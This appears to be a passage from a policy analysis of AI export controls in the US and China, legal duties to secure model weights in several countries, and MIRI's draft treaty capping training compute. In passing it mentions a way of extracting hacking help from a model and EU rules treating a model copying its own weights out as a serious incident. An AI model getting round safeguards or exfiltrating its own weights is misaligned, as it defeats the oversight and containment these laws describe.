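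The June letter raised a different question, because Anthropic was selling a service rather than publishing a file. Foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, but American users have some right to receive information, and all of them lost access. The government could answer that it never asked Anthropic to cut Americans off, and that it was controlling a tool for breaking into computers, not the opinions the model expressed. The government has a good case on the model's function, but its procedure is harder to defend, because an open-ended licence requirement with no stated reason shares some of the faults the court found in *Bernstein*.

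### How allies reacted

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, raised the shutdown at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch attended by Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

The restriction applied to French businesses even though they had done nothing to prompt it and France is an ally. Under 4E091, an allied country would at least have been on a list. Allies have few good alternatives, since the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to National Law Review. Many national AI projects also start from an American or Chinese model.

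Four days after the shutdown, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. A company in Lyon that had lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and keep it, whatever the US or Chinese government did next. If the United States often withdraws access at short notice, it will push foreign customers towards open-weight models.

### China's Announcement No. 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It has often used the catalogue to protect industries in which it leads. For example, the revision in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. In 2020, China added certain algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration tried to force the sale of TikTok's American business.

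On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of those 23 that would be prohibited and 17 that would need a licence.

The prohibited items include AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the AI meets certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include powerful agents for use in such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the items that would need a licence, including software for finding vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and methods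 of linking more than 10,000 AI chips into a cluster.

Models trained on "important data", a category one step below core data, would also need a licence. A developer would be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training set and it met several safety conditions. The requirement would apply even if the data stayed in China, because the ministries are concerned with what the model has learned from it.

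The entry that matters most for containment covers the core technology of large models: their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. This is broader than 4E091, which covered only weights. A Chinese company might need a licence to explain to a foreign partner how it trained its model, even if the weights never left China.

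### Three alternative tests

A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

1. The developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size test applies to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data and size requirements as separate, so on their reading a model of 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data.

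Consider a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, trained on 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for pre-training gives

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 12 per cent of the compute threshold. Post-training would have to use more than seven times as much compute as pre-training to reach the threshold. But the size test counts every parameter, active or not, and the model has exactly 2 trillion, so its developer would need a licence. The table compares the model with three others.

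| Model | Total parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Compute test | Size test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not met | Met |
| The same model with 5 per cent fewer inactive and active parameters in total | 1.9 trillion | About 1.2 × 10^25 | Not met | Not met |
| A model that uses all its parameters for every token, trained on 40 trillion tokens | 420 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Met | Not met |
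| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Not met | Not met |

At present, China's controls cover models almost entirely because of the size test. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites Epoch AI's estimate that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. The American threshold alone would therefore have covered none of them. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they favour sparse designs, which a compute test underestimates.

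A developer can get under the size limit by leaving out a few parameters, as the second row shows. The top-ten test is meant to catch such a model if it is good enough. The draft lists overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide usage as measures, but doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and a place in the top ten on any one measure might be enough. A cheap model of modest ability could qualify because many people use it.

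The top-ten test also differs from a fixed threshold because its standard rises as models improve, so a model that needed a licence in January may not need one in June. This is useful to a government that wants to protect its companies' lead, but it makes for a poor safety rule, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after ten better models come out.

### What Chinese developers can still do abroad

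The Ministry of Commerce answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The deciding factor, according to the ministry, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

A Chinese developer could therefore offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website without a licence. Small versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt, although their weights do leave the country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, but the ministry might grant one automatically if the servers belonged to the developer's own cloud.

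The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so anyone may still share Kimi K3 even though it exceeds the size limit. They do cover the publication of a new model, because its weights are secret until release. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, with approval more or less on application. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, so the draft may speed up the spread of weights in the short term.

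Even an automatic licence would give the government advance notice of every major open release. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, they could stop granting licences automatically, without a new law. The United States has no comparable procedure for open-weight models.

### The registration duty

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and had not published a final catalogue by early December. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as undecided, and two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes proposed. The prohibitions, licences and exemptions are therefore not yet law, and the final versions may differ.

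But the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and they must also register exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what companies must declare, including the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

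Registering does not give a company a licence, and companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk suspects the ministry is collecting data on how models leave China before it settles the final rules. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases and code shared within a corporate group.

In the first known cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and completed open releases and foreign licensing deals by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an incentive to publicise a success, so these cases do not show how the ministry would treat a release that worried it.

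### The two systems compared

| | US classification 4E091 | US letter of 12 June 2026 | China's Announcement No. 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Closed weights | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weights, source code, architecture and training methods |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations | Named in the letter | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten |
| Hosting abroad | Licence | Licence | Licence, possibly automatic on the developer's own cloud |
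| Online access for foreigners | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
| Published weights | Not covered | Not applicable | Not covered; automatic licences planned for new releases |
| Aim | Keep advanced models from adversaries | No reason given; legal basis was the risk of military-intelligence use | Keep AI safe and controllable while encouraging open source |
| Position in early December 2026 | Never enforced; presumably repealed | Lifted on 30 June | Draft; registration in force |

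The Chinese draft would have covered the worked example, but 4E091 would not have. A closed model with 420 billion parameters, all active, would have met the compute test in both.

China's stated aim is also incomplete. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes the catalogue as a way to safeguard the country's economic and technological interests, and complains that foreign governments force Chinese companies to give up technology. ChinaTalk likewise reads the controls on frontier models and chip designs as mainly about intellectual property, and those on hacking and training data as mainly about security. The exemption for online access supports this reading, because it lets Chinese companies earn money from foreign customers without showing them how the model works, but does not stop those customers from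 misusing the model.

### Conflicting demands on one company

American and Chinese rules conflict most clearly when Chinese developers want to run their models abroad. The Chinese draft makes this easiest in data centres that the developers build and operate themselves, but American export law is most restrictive there because BIS has a presumption against licensing advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. The developers could install Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using them also "risks violating" American export law. If they rent Nvidia chips from someone else, they have to stay under the American limit for each data centre and may lose the automatic Chinese licence.

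Investors' demands can also conflict with export controls. Since August 2023 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Global Times reports that some American funds have responded by requiring companies they own shares in to leave China altogether, and that one AI video company closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its staff and technology to the United States. A company that tried to make such a move now would probably have to register the transfer first. Under the final rules, it might need a licence, or the transfer might be prohibited.

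The Chinese government has already blocked a similar departure. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk expects the new rules to give Beijing a more direct way to stop such sales, since moving a company's headquarters would no longer free its technology from Chinese control.

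A developer with researchers in both countries could need two licences for the same project. Suppose a company in California has a team in Shanghai that writes training code for a model large enough to meet the Chinese tests. Sending the code to California would need Chinese permission. If BIS then issued a letter like the one to Anthropic, the Shanghai team would need American permission to use the finished model. Neither government has promised to consider the other's decision, and a refusal by either would prevent one team from using the other's work.

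### Where the two aims coincide

Both governments are worried about models that are good at hacking. A way to get hacking help from Fable 5 led to the June letter. China would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code and require licences for AI that finds vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Commerce says that such technology might reach non-state attackers and that AI should remain under human control, which are reasons an American official could accept. It also offers to talk with other countries about the spread of AI and the loss of control over it.

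Both governments also want to know about powerful models before their public release. The American review is voluntary and focuses on hacking. China requires registration, but only for exports. A Chinese developer that offers a model abroad only through an API does not have to register it, although a foreign criminal might find it just as useful as a model with published weights.

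## Unequal security duties where weights are held

Export law governs whether weights may leave a country, while other laws determine how well a company that stores them must guard them, whom it must tell about a theft, and what the local authorities can demand. Most of these other laws don't mention weights, and a developer with copies in five countries may have to follow five sets of them at once.

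### A plan or a standard

The American state laws require a developer to publish a security plan and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The act sets no minimum standard for these practices.

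Suppose one developer promises two-person approval for every access to its weights, and another promises only passwords and regular software updates. The first breaks the law if it lets the approvals lapse for a month, while the second can comply for years with much weaker security. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising little. Publishing the plans should discourage this, because customers and journalists can compare them, but a developer may black out anything that would endanger its own cybersecurity, which could include most of what a reader needs to judge the plan.

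The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, has almost the same list, though it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking, and the state receives a redacted report. An auditor could catch the company that let its approvals lapse but would probably pass the one that promised only passwords.

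The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028 and lets them choose the safeguards. This duty is weaker and starts later than the one Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, which requires safeguards against theft from January 2027.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets a vague standard. Providers of models with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. A developer that signs the Code sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it will defend against, which must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects. It must also meet a list of objectives, with measures that include keeping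 a register of every device and place that stores the weights, encrypting the weights in storage and transit, checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code therefore sets a minimum but doesn't require a particular level on RAND's scale. A developer could choose a security goal that excludes defending against attacks by leading states, although the maker of one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it expects no interest from them. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate.

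The Code's security commitment has an unusual exemption for any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, many closed models will become exempt within a year of release. The Code does not specify whether to compare overall ability or each dangerous ability separately.

The EU's security standard may not cover models that a developer never releases, which are the ones most worth stealing. The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories of the Code promise to protect a model throughout its life, but it is uncertain whether the law applies to a model used only in-house. The three American state laws do cover internal use, but they set no security standard.

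### The duties compared

Britain, China, India and Malaysia have no law specifically on securing weights, so the table gives the general cybersecurity rules that would apply to a developer or data centre there.

| Law | Who has the duty | Security level named | Who checks | Deadline for reporting a theft | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | None; own goal plus listed objectives | The Commission's AI Office | 5 days | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
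| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | None | No routine check; Attorney General can sue | 15 days, only after death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | None | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, only after death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | None | Independent auditor from 2028; Attorney General can sue | 72 hours, only after death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million |
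| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025 | Larger data centres | None | Sector regulator | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | £17 million or 4 per cent of world turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's Cybersecurity Law and incident rules | Network operators | Five grades, by importance of the system | Police and accredited testers | 1 to 4 hours for serious incidents | 10 million yuan |
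| India's CERT-In directions | Companies and data centres | None | CERT-In, the national cyber agency | 6 hours | A year in prison, a fine, or both |
| Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 | Designated operators of critical infrastructure | None in the act | Auditor, at least every two years | 6 hours | 10 years in prison, 500,000 ringgit, or both |

China's grades measure how much damage a system's failure would do, whereas RAND's levels measure the strength of the attacker. A high Chinese grade therefore does not show that a data centre could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

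The fines differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $3 million in the United States. Such a company takes in more than $3 million an hour, so in the United States the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

Security duties also depend on whether a law applies to the developer or to the data centre. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's law does not cover companies that only host other companies' models. A data centre in Buffalo could store a frontier model for someone else with no duty under the act. The British bill covers the data centre, whatever it stores, but not the developer.

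### Thefts that nobody has to report

In California, New York and Illinois, the theft of weights becomes a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and gives it to that country's own developers. Nobody is hurt, so the developer does not have to tell any of the three states. (A company listed on an American stock exchange would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the loss was material.)

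New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, under which theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights was an incident in itself if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition. The change made compliance simpler for developers, but it removed the only provision in the three states that would have covered a theft that had not yet caused harm.

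The European Commission's Code treats the removal of weights as a serious incident in itself, whether a thief or the model removes them. The developer must file a first report within five days of learning, or strongly suspecting, that its model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The government of the country where weights are held may learn of a theft long before the developer's own government does. If someone stole a California developer's weights from a data centre in Mumbai, the operator would have six hours to report the theft to the Indian government, but the developer might never have to report it to California.

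Reporting by any of these deadlines would come too late to stop a theft in progress, since copying a large model may take only a few hours. A prompt report is still useful to other developers whose systems have the same flaw and to defenders who need to know that someone has the model without its safeguards, but fifteen days is a long time for either group to wait.

### Why developers copy weights abroad

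A developer could keep every copy of a model's weights in its home country and serve the world over the internet. Speed is the usual reason for keeping copies abroad, but it justifies copies in a few regions of the world, and hardly one in every country. Mumbai is about 13,000 km from the data centres of northern Virginia, so a signal in fibre needs at least 130 milliseconds for the round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice that delay. It affects spoken conversation more, and it adds at least 26 seconds when an agent calls the model 200 times in a row.

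Electricity is a stronger reason. Some American grids take years to connect a campus that draws a gigawatt. The Gulf states have plenty of energy, land and money, and can build faster.

Some countries also require companies to store certain data domestically. India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data in India since 2018, and China requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and important data in the country. A model has to receive a customer's records to work on them, so if a bank cannot send its records abroad, the developer has to host the model in the bank's country.

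Some customers want national control over the AI they depend on, which can mean several things. A government may only want its citizens' data to stay in the country, or it may want local staff to run the servers, to hold the encryption keys itself, or to own a model outright. Each step gives the customer more independence and the developer less control over the weights. Since 2025, for example, Google has sold a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre, even with no outside connection, and relies on confidential computing to protect the weights. When the copy is disconnected, Google cannot monitor it for attacks or switch it off remotely.

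### What the host state can do

The mildest power is inspection. Regulators can enter a data centre to check its safety, imports or cybersecurity, and in doing so learn which chips it has and who works there. The European Commission can go further and require access to a model, through an interface or the source code, to evaluate it.

A court or ministry can also order people to help it decrypt data. In Britain, the authorities can require someone to hand over an encryption key, usually with a judge's permission, and refusal is a crime. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order whoever runs a computer to help decrypt what is on it, and refusing carries up to seven years in prison. Legislators wrote these powers with criminals' messages in mind, but the wording is general enough that a government could try to use them on model weights. Local employees would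 then face prison if they followed a developer's instructions to refuse.

Finally, the state can take the machines, but an open seizure may not yield usable weights. If the police unplug the servers, the decrypted weights in the chips' memory disappear, and the disks hold only encrypted files. If the developer keeps the keys in another country, it can refuse to supply them.

Secret cooperation is more dangerous. A host state could order the operator to leave the servers running, admit a few engineers and tell nobody. Confidential computing may not withstand a physical attack on the chip, and a state that controls the building can take as long as it needs to carry one out. A developer that never hears of the order cannot challenge it in court. Even if the developer knew about the handover, it might not have to report it, since a transfer under a valid local order may not count as unauthorised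 access.

One remedy is for the host to give up these powers by treaty. Luxembourg did this in 2017, when it agreed with Estonia to treat a data centre holding copies of Estonian state records much like an embassy, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law. Such an arrangement would protect weights against an ordinary court order, but in a crisis it would depend on the host keeping its word. A host would have more reason to break its word over a frontier model, which almost any state could use, than Luxembourg had over records such as Estonia's land registry, which it had little reason to want.

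### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of American developers putting large amounts of computing power under another state's jurisdiction. In May 2025 the US and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a 1-gigawatt part of it called Stargate UAE. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At the power use assumed earlier for H200s, that is enough for about 148,000 chips. In groups of 64, those chips could run about 2,300 copies of a large model.

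The security terms come mainly through American chip licences. When the campus was announced, the White House said the UAE would align its national security rules with America's and prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, on condition that the company met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft, which has its own licences for chips in the UAE, described its conditions in similarly general terms.

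These conditions respond to the fear that chips or computing time will end up with Chinese companies. G42 had used Huawei equipment and agreed to remove it around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Counting chips and screening tenants address that fear well but do much less to protect weights, whose security depends on who can enter the data centre, who holds the keys and what the local authorities can order. The announcements did not specify a security level for weights or mention any limit on the UAE's powers of search and seizure.

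When the governments announced the campus, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the UAE's national security adviser. That is no evidence of bad intent, and the UAE has strong reasons to behave well, since it needs new American chips every year or two. But a developer that relies on its landlord to resist the state has less protection when the same person holds a senior position in both. The developer can best protect itself by keeping the encryption keys elsewhere, employing its own guards and staff, and sending only models whose loss it could tolerate.

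### The weakest site

Copies of the same weights are equally useful to a thief, who needs only one. If the yearly risk of theft at site i is p_i, and the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Suppose a developer has four well-guarded sites with a risk of 1 per cent each and a fifth with a risk of 30 per cent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.70, or about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured such risks, so these numbers only illustrate how they combine.

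| Change | Risk in one year | Risk over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 70% |
| Make the four good sites perfect | 30% | 66% |
| Halve the risk at the weak site | 18% | 46% |
| Bring the weak site to 1 per cent | 5% | 14% |
| Keep no copy at the weak site | 4% | 11% |

Perfect security at the four stronger sites would be extremely expensive and would reduce the overall risk very little. Halving the risk at the weak site would reduce the overall risk about five times as much and is probably easier, because a site with a 30 per cent risk is likely to lack some ordinary security measures.

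Assuming independence barely affects the result. If the five individual risks are right, the total must be between 30 per cent, the risk at the weak site alone, and 34 per cent, the sum of all five. However, the individual risks themselves depend on each other and on what the developer does.

Sites often share software, suppliers and administrators, so a single flaw can expose them all. If the chance of such a flaw is 5 per cent each year, the total risk rises to 36 per cent, and closing the weak site lowers it to only 9 per cent, rather than the 4 per cent expected without a shared flaw. A thief who enters through the weak site can also use its connections to reach the others, which might hold newer models.

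The risk at the good sites may be 1 per cent partly because thieves have an easier target. If closing the weak site sent attackers to the other four and raised the risk at each to 5 per cent, the total risk would be 19 per cent. That is still much better than 33 per cent, but the gain is smaller than the table shows. Where the danger comes from the host state, a change of government or a war raises the risk at all its sites together, so five data centres in one country are close to a single site in this respect.

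This is a reason for lawmakers to favour duties that apply to the developer wherever it keeps the weights. A British law on British data centres can improve only the British site, which may be one of the four good ones. Article 55 covers the model and its physical infrastructure without naming a place, so a developer that sells the model in Europe arguably has to protect its copy in Abu Dhabi as well. The Commission cannot send inspectors there without the UAE's consent, but it can ask for the register of copies and fine the developer.

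### Raising the floor

Chip licences are the quickest way to improve security at a weak site. BIS could require a foreign data centre to protect any frontier weights it stores to a specified security level, admit outside auditors and report break-ins, and could refuse the next shipment if the centre did not comply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went in this direction by attaching security requirements to its authorisations for foreign data centres. But such conditions work only where a licence is required. Now that the rule is gone, buyers in most allied countries do not need a licence, and American-owned data centres in Malaysia usually do not either. A condition that exists only in a licence can also be dropped in the next round of trade talks.

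If countries recognised each other's audits, a developer with sites in ten countries would not need ten inspections, each of which would expose its defences to another group of outsiders. The three American state laws already allow a limited form of recognition. Each lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though Illinois also requires that rule to include independent audits. None extends this to foreign law, and differences with the European Code suggest that doing so would be awkward. The Code's five-day reporting deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, and its definition of a reportable theft is broader than either state's.

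Under an existing arrangement called the Common Criteria, around 30 countries accept each other's tests of secure IT products. In 2014 the members limited automatic recognition mostly to a low level of assurance. They still trusted foreign laboratories to test ordinary products, but kept the most sensitive evaluations for themselves or close partners. States are likely to treat weights the same way, accepting foreign audits up to about SL3 and insisting on their own auditors above it.

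Recognition also needs a common standard, because otherwise audits in different countries would certify different things. Several documents could serve as a starting point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the security chapter of the European Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common model is emerging among the American states. RAND's levels have the advantage of specifying the attacker, which the laws leave to the developer.

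A good standard for weights could partly take effect in the United States without new legislation. The state laws already require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a company that ignored a recognised standard would have to explain itself in public. But the state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's likely targets of an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

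The surest remedy in the table is to keep no copy at the weak site. A developer could do this for its newest model without leaving the country altogether. It could keep that model at a few well-guarded sites, serve distant customers from there, and place in riskier countries only older models whose dangerous abilities open models have already matched. Customers whose records cannot leave the country would have to use an older model, and the developer would lose some sales to rivals that accept more risk.

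### The objection from countries without frontier models

If the weights of the best models stay in a few places, those places will mostly be in the United States and perhaps a few close allies. Other countries will rent access to these models at prices and on conditions set abroad, and their hospitals and ministries will send their queries across the border. A government such as India's or Kenya's can fairly point out that this security policy also benefits American companies.

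The June 2026 shutdown strengthened the objection. Mondaq's analysis raises the question of how much, if at all, businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI when a policy change can remove it overnight.

Keeping a copy of the model in France does not necessarily solve this. The June letter covered foreign users wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy in Paris too. As long as the developer holds the keys, a data centre on French soil gives France faster service, jobs and local data storage, but not independence. If France holds the keys, it can keep the model running whatever the US government decides, but it can also copy the model, remove its safeguards or let it be stolen. No division of the keys avoids this trade-off, because if both must agree before the model runs, either can stop it, and if France can run it alone, the developer can no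 longer contain it.

Dependent countries could instead ask for promises of access, such as a long notice period before any cut-off and an exemption for hospitals and essential services. These would address the practical harm without creating more copies of the weights to guard. But they would bind the American government only as far as it chose, so a cautious state would want its own fallback. Open-weight models provide one today, though they are some months behind the best models. A tax office can tolerate that delay, but it is much harder to accept for a cyber-defence agency facing attackers who have the newest models. Such agencies have the strongest case for access on terms that a supplier cannot change suddenly.

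## International agreements on compute

Many of the gaps between national laws would close if the states with the most chips accepted the same limits and let each other verify compliance. No states have done so. Detailed proposals exist, but each government fears that it would keep to the limits while a rival secretly broke them.

### Why neither state stops first

Suppose two states each choose between racing and restraint, which means training no model above an agreed size. The table shows both states' scores for each outcome, with state A's first.

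| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer joint restraint, which gives them 3 points each, to a joint race, which gives them 1 each. But each state gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives it 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

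The score of 4 for racing alone is disputable because it assumes the winner can control what it builds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that everyone would lose a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. If both governments believed this and valued racing alone at only 2, A would do best to show restraint whenever it thought B was more likely than not to do the same. Convincing governments of the danger would therefore help, but each would still fear being the only one to stop.

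### Detection and penalties

Inspections make cheating less attractive. Suppose that B is honest, and let d be the chance that B discovers A's secret race in time to respond. The agreement then collapses, both states race, and A also pays a penalty F, such as sanctions or the loss of its chips. Honest members face a risk too. Let f be the chance that someone wrongly concludes that an honest A has cheated, with the same consequences. A's expected scores are

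secret racing = 4 − d × (3 + F)

honest membership = 3 − f × (2 + F)

Without inspections, d and f are both zero, so cheating scores 4 and complying scores 3. The next table uses assumed values of 60 per cent for d and 25 per cent for f.

| Penalty F | Secret racing | Honest membership | Staying out, so that both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 7 | −2.0 | 0.75 | 1 |

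With these numbers, the risk that the agreement will collapse is enough to deter cheating. A penalty of 2 strengthens the deterrent, but a penalty of 7 leaves even an honest member worse off than if it had never signed.

Better detection lowers only the value of cheating, while a heavier penalty also hurts honest members if false accusations are possible. A government that expects its rival to invent accusations will therefore avoid an agreement with severe automatic penalties, or insist on a say in deciding who has cheated.

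### MIRI's draft agreement

In their paper, Scher and colleagues at MIRI present a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The numbers in it are their best guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. By comparison, the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and DeepSeek V4's pre-training used almost that much. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and agree in writing before training began. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need Chinese and American permission. Below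 10^22 FLOP, developers could train freely.

To make the cap enforceable, the draft would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The limit in the American remote-access rule is about 47 times higher. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but many small clusters would have to move. States would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their first data centre.

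The treaty text gives states 120 days to find, list and gather all these clusters. The slower timetable in the appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, reaches those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and leaves the smallest until the second year. It looks more realistic, since Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

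A cap on compute loses its effect as training becomes more efficient, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across undeclared sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials could interview researchers and follow their careers, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside former AI companies.

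Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Monitoring so few people is feasible. But tens of millions of people have some training in the field, and according to the draft's own commentary, a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The research ban is therefore much harder to verify than the cap on large training runs, though the cap may eventually depend on the ban.

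### Who would run the inspections

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose new thresholds. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

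The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, which would also run their own checks. This arrangement suits two rivals that would not trust an international agency's verdict. It protects other members less, because the two governments would see those members' declarations and decide what to do about them.

The draft also describes a gradual route to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and some disclosure about chips. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test the inspections on each other. The treaty would take effect more widely only after that. Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path, without recommending it over others.

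### Old weights, small clusters and outsiders in MIRI's draft

People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The draft has no provision for recalling these models, but it bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an old model further.

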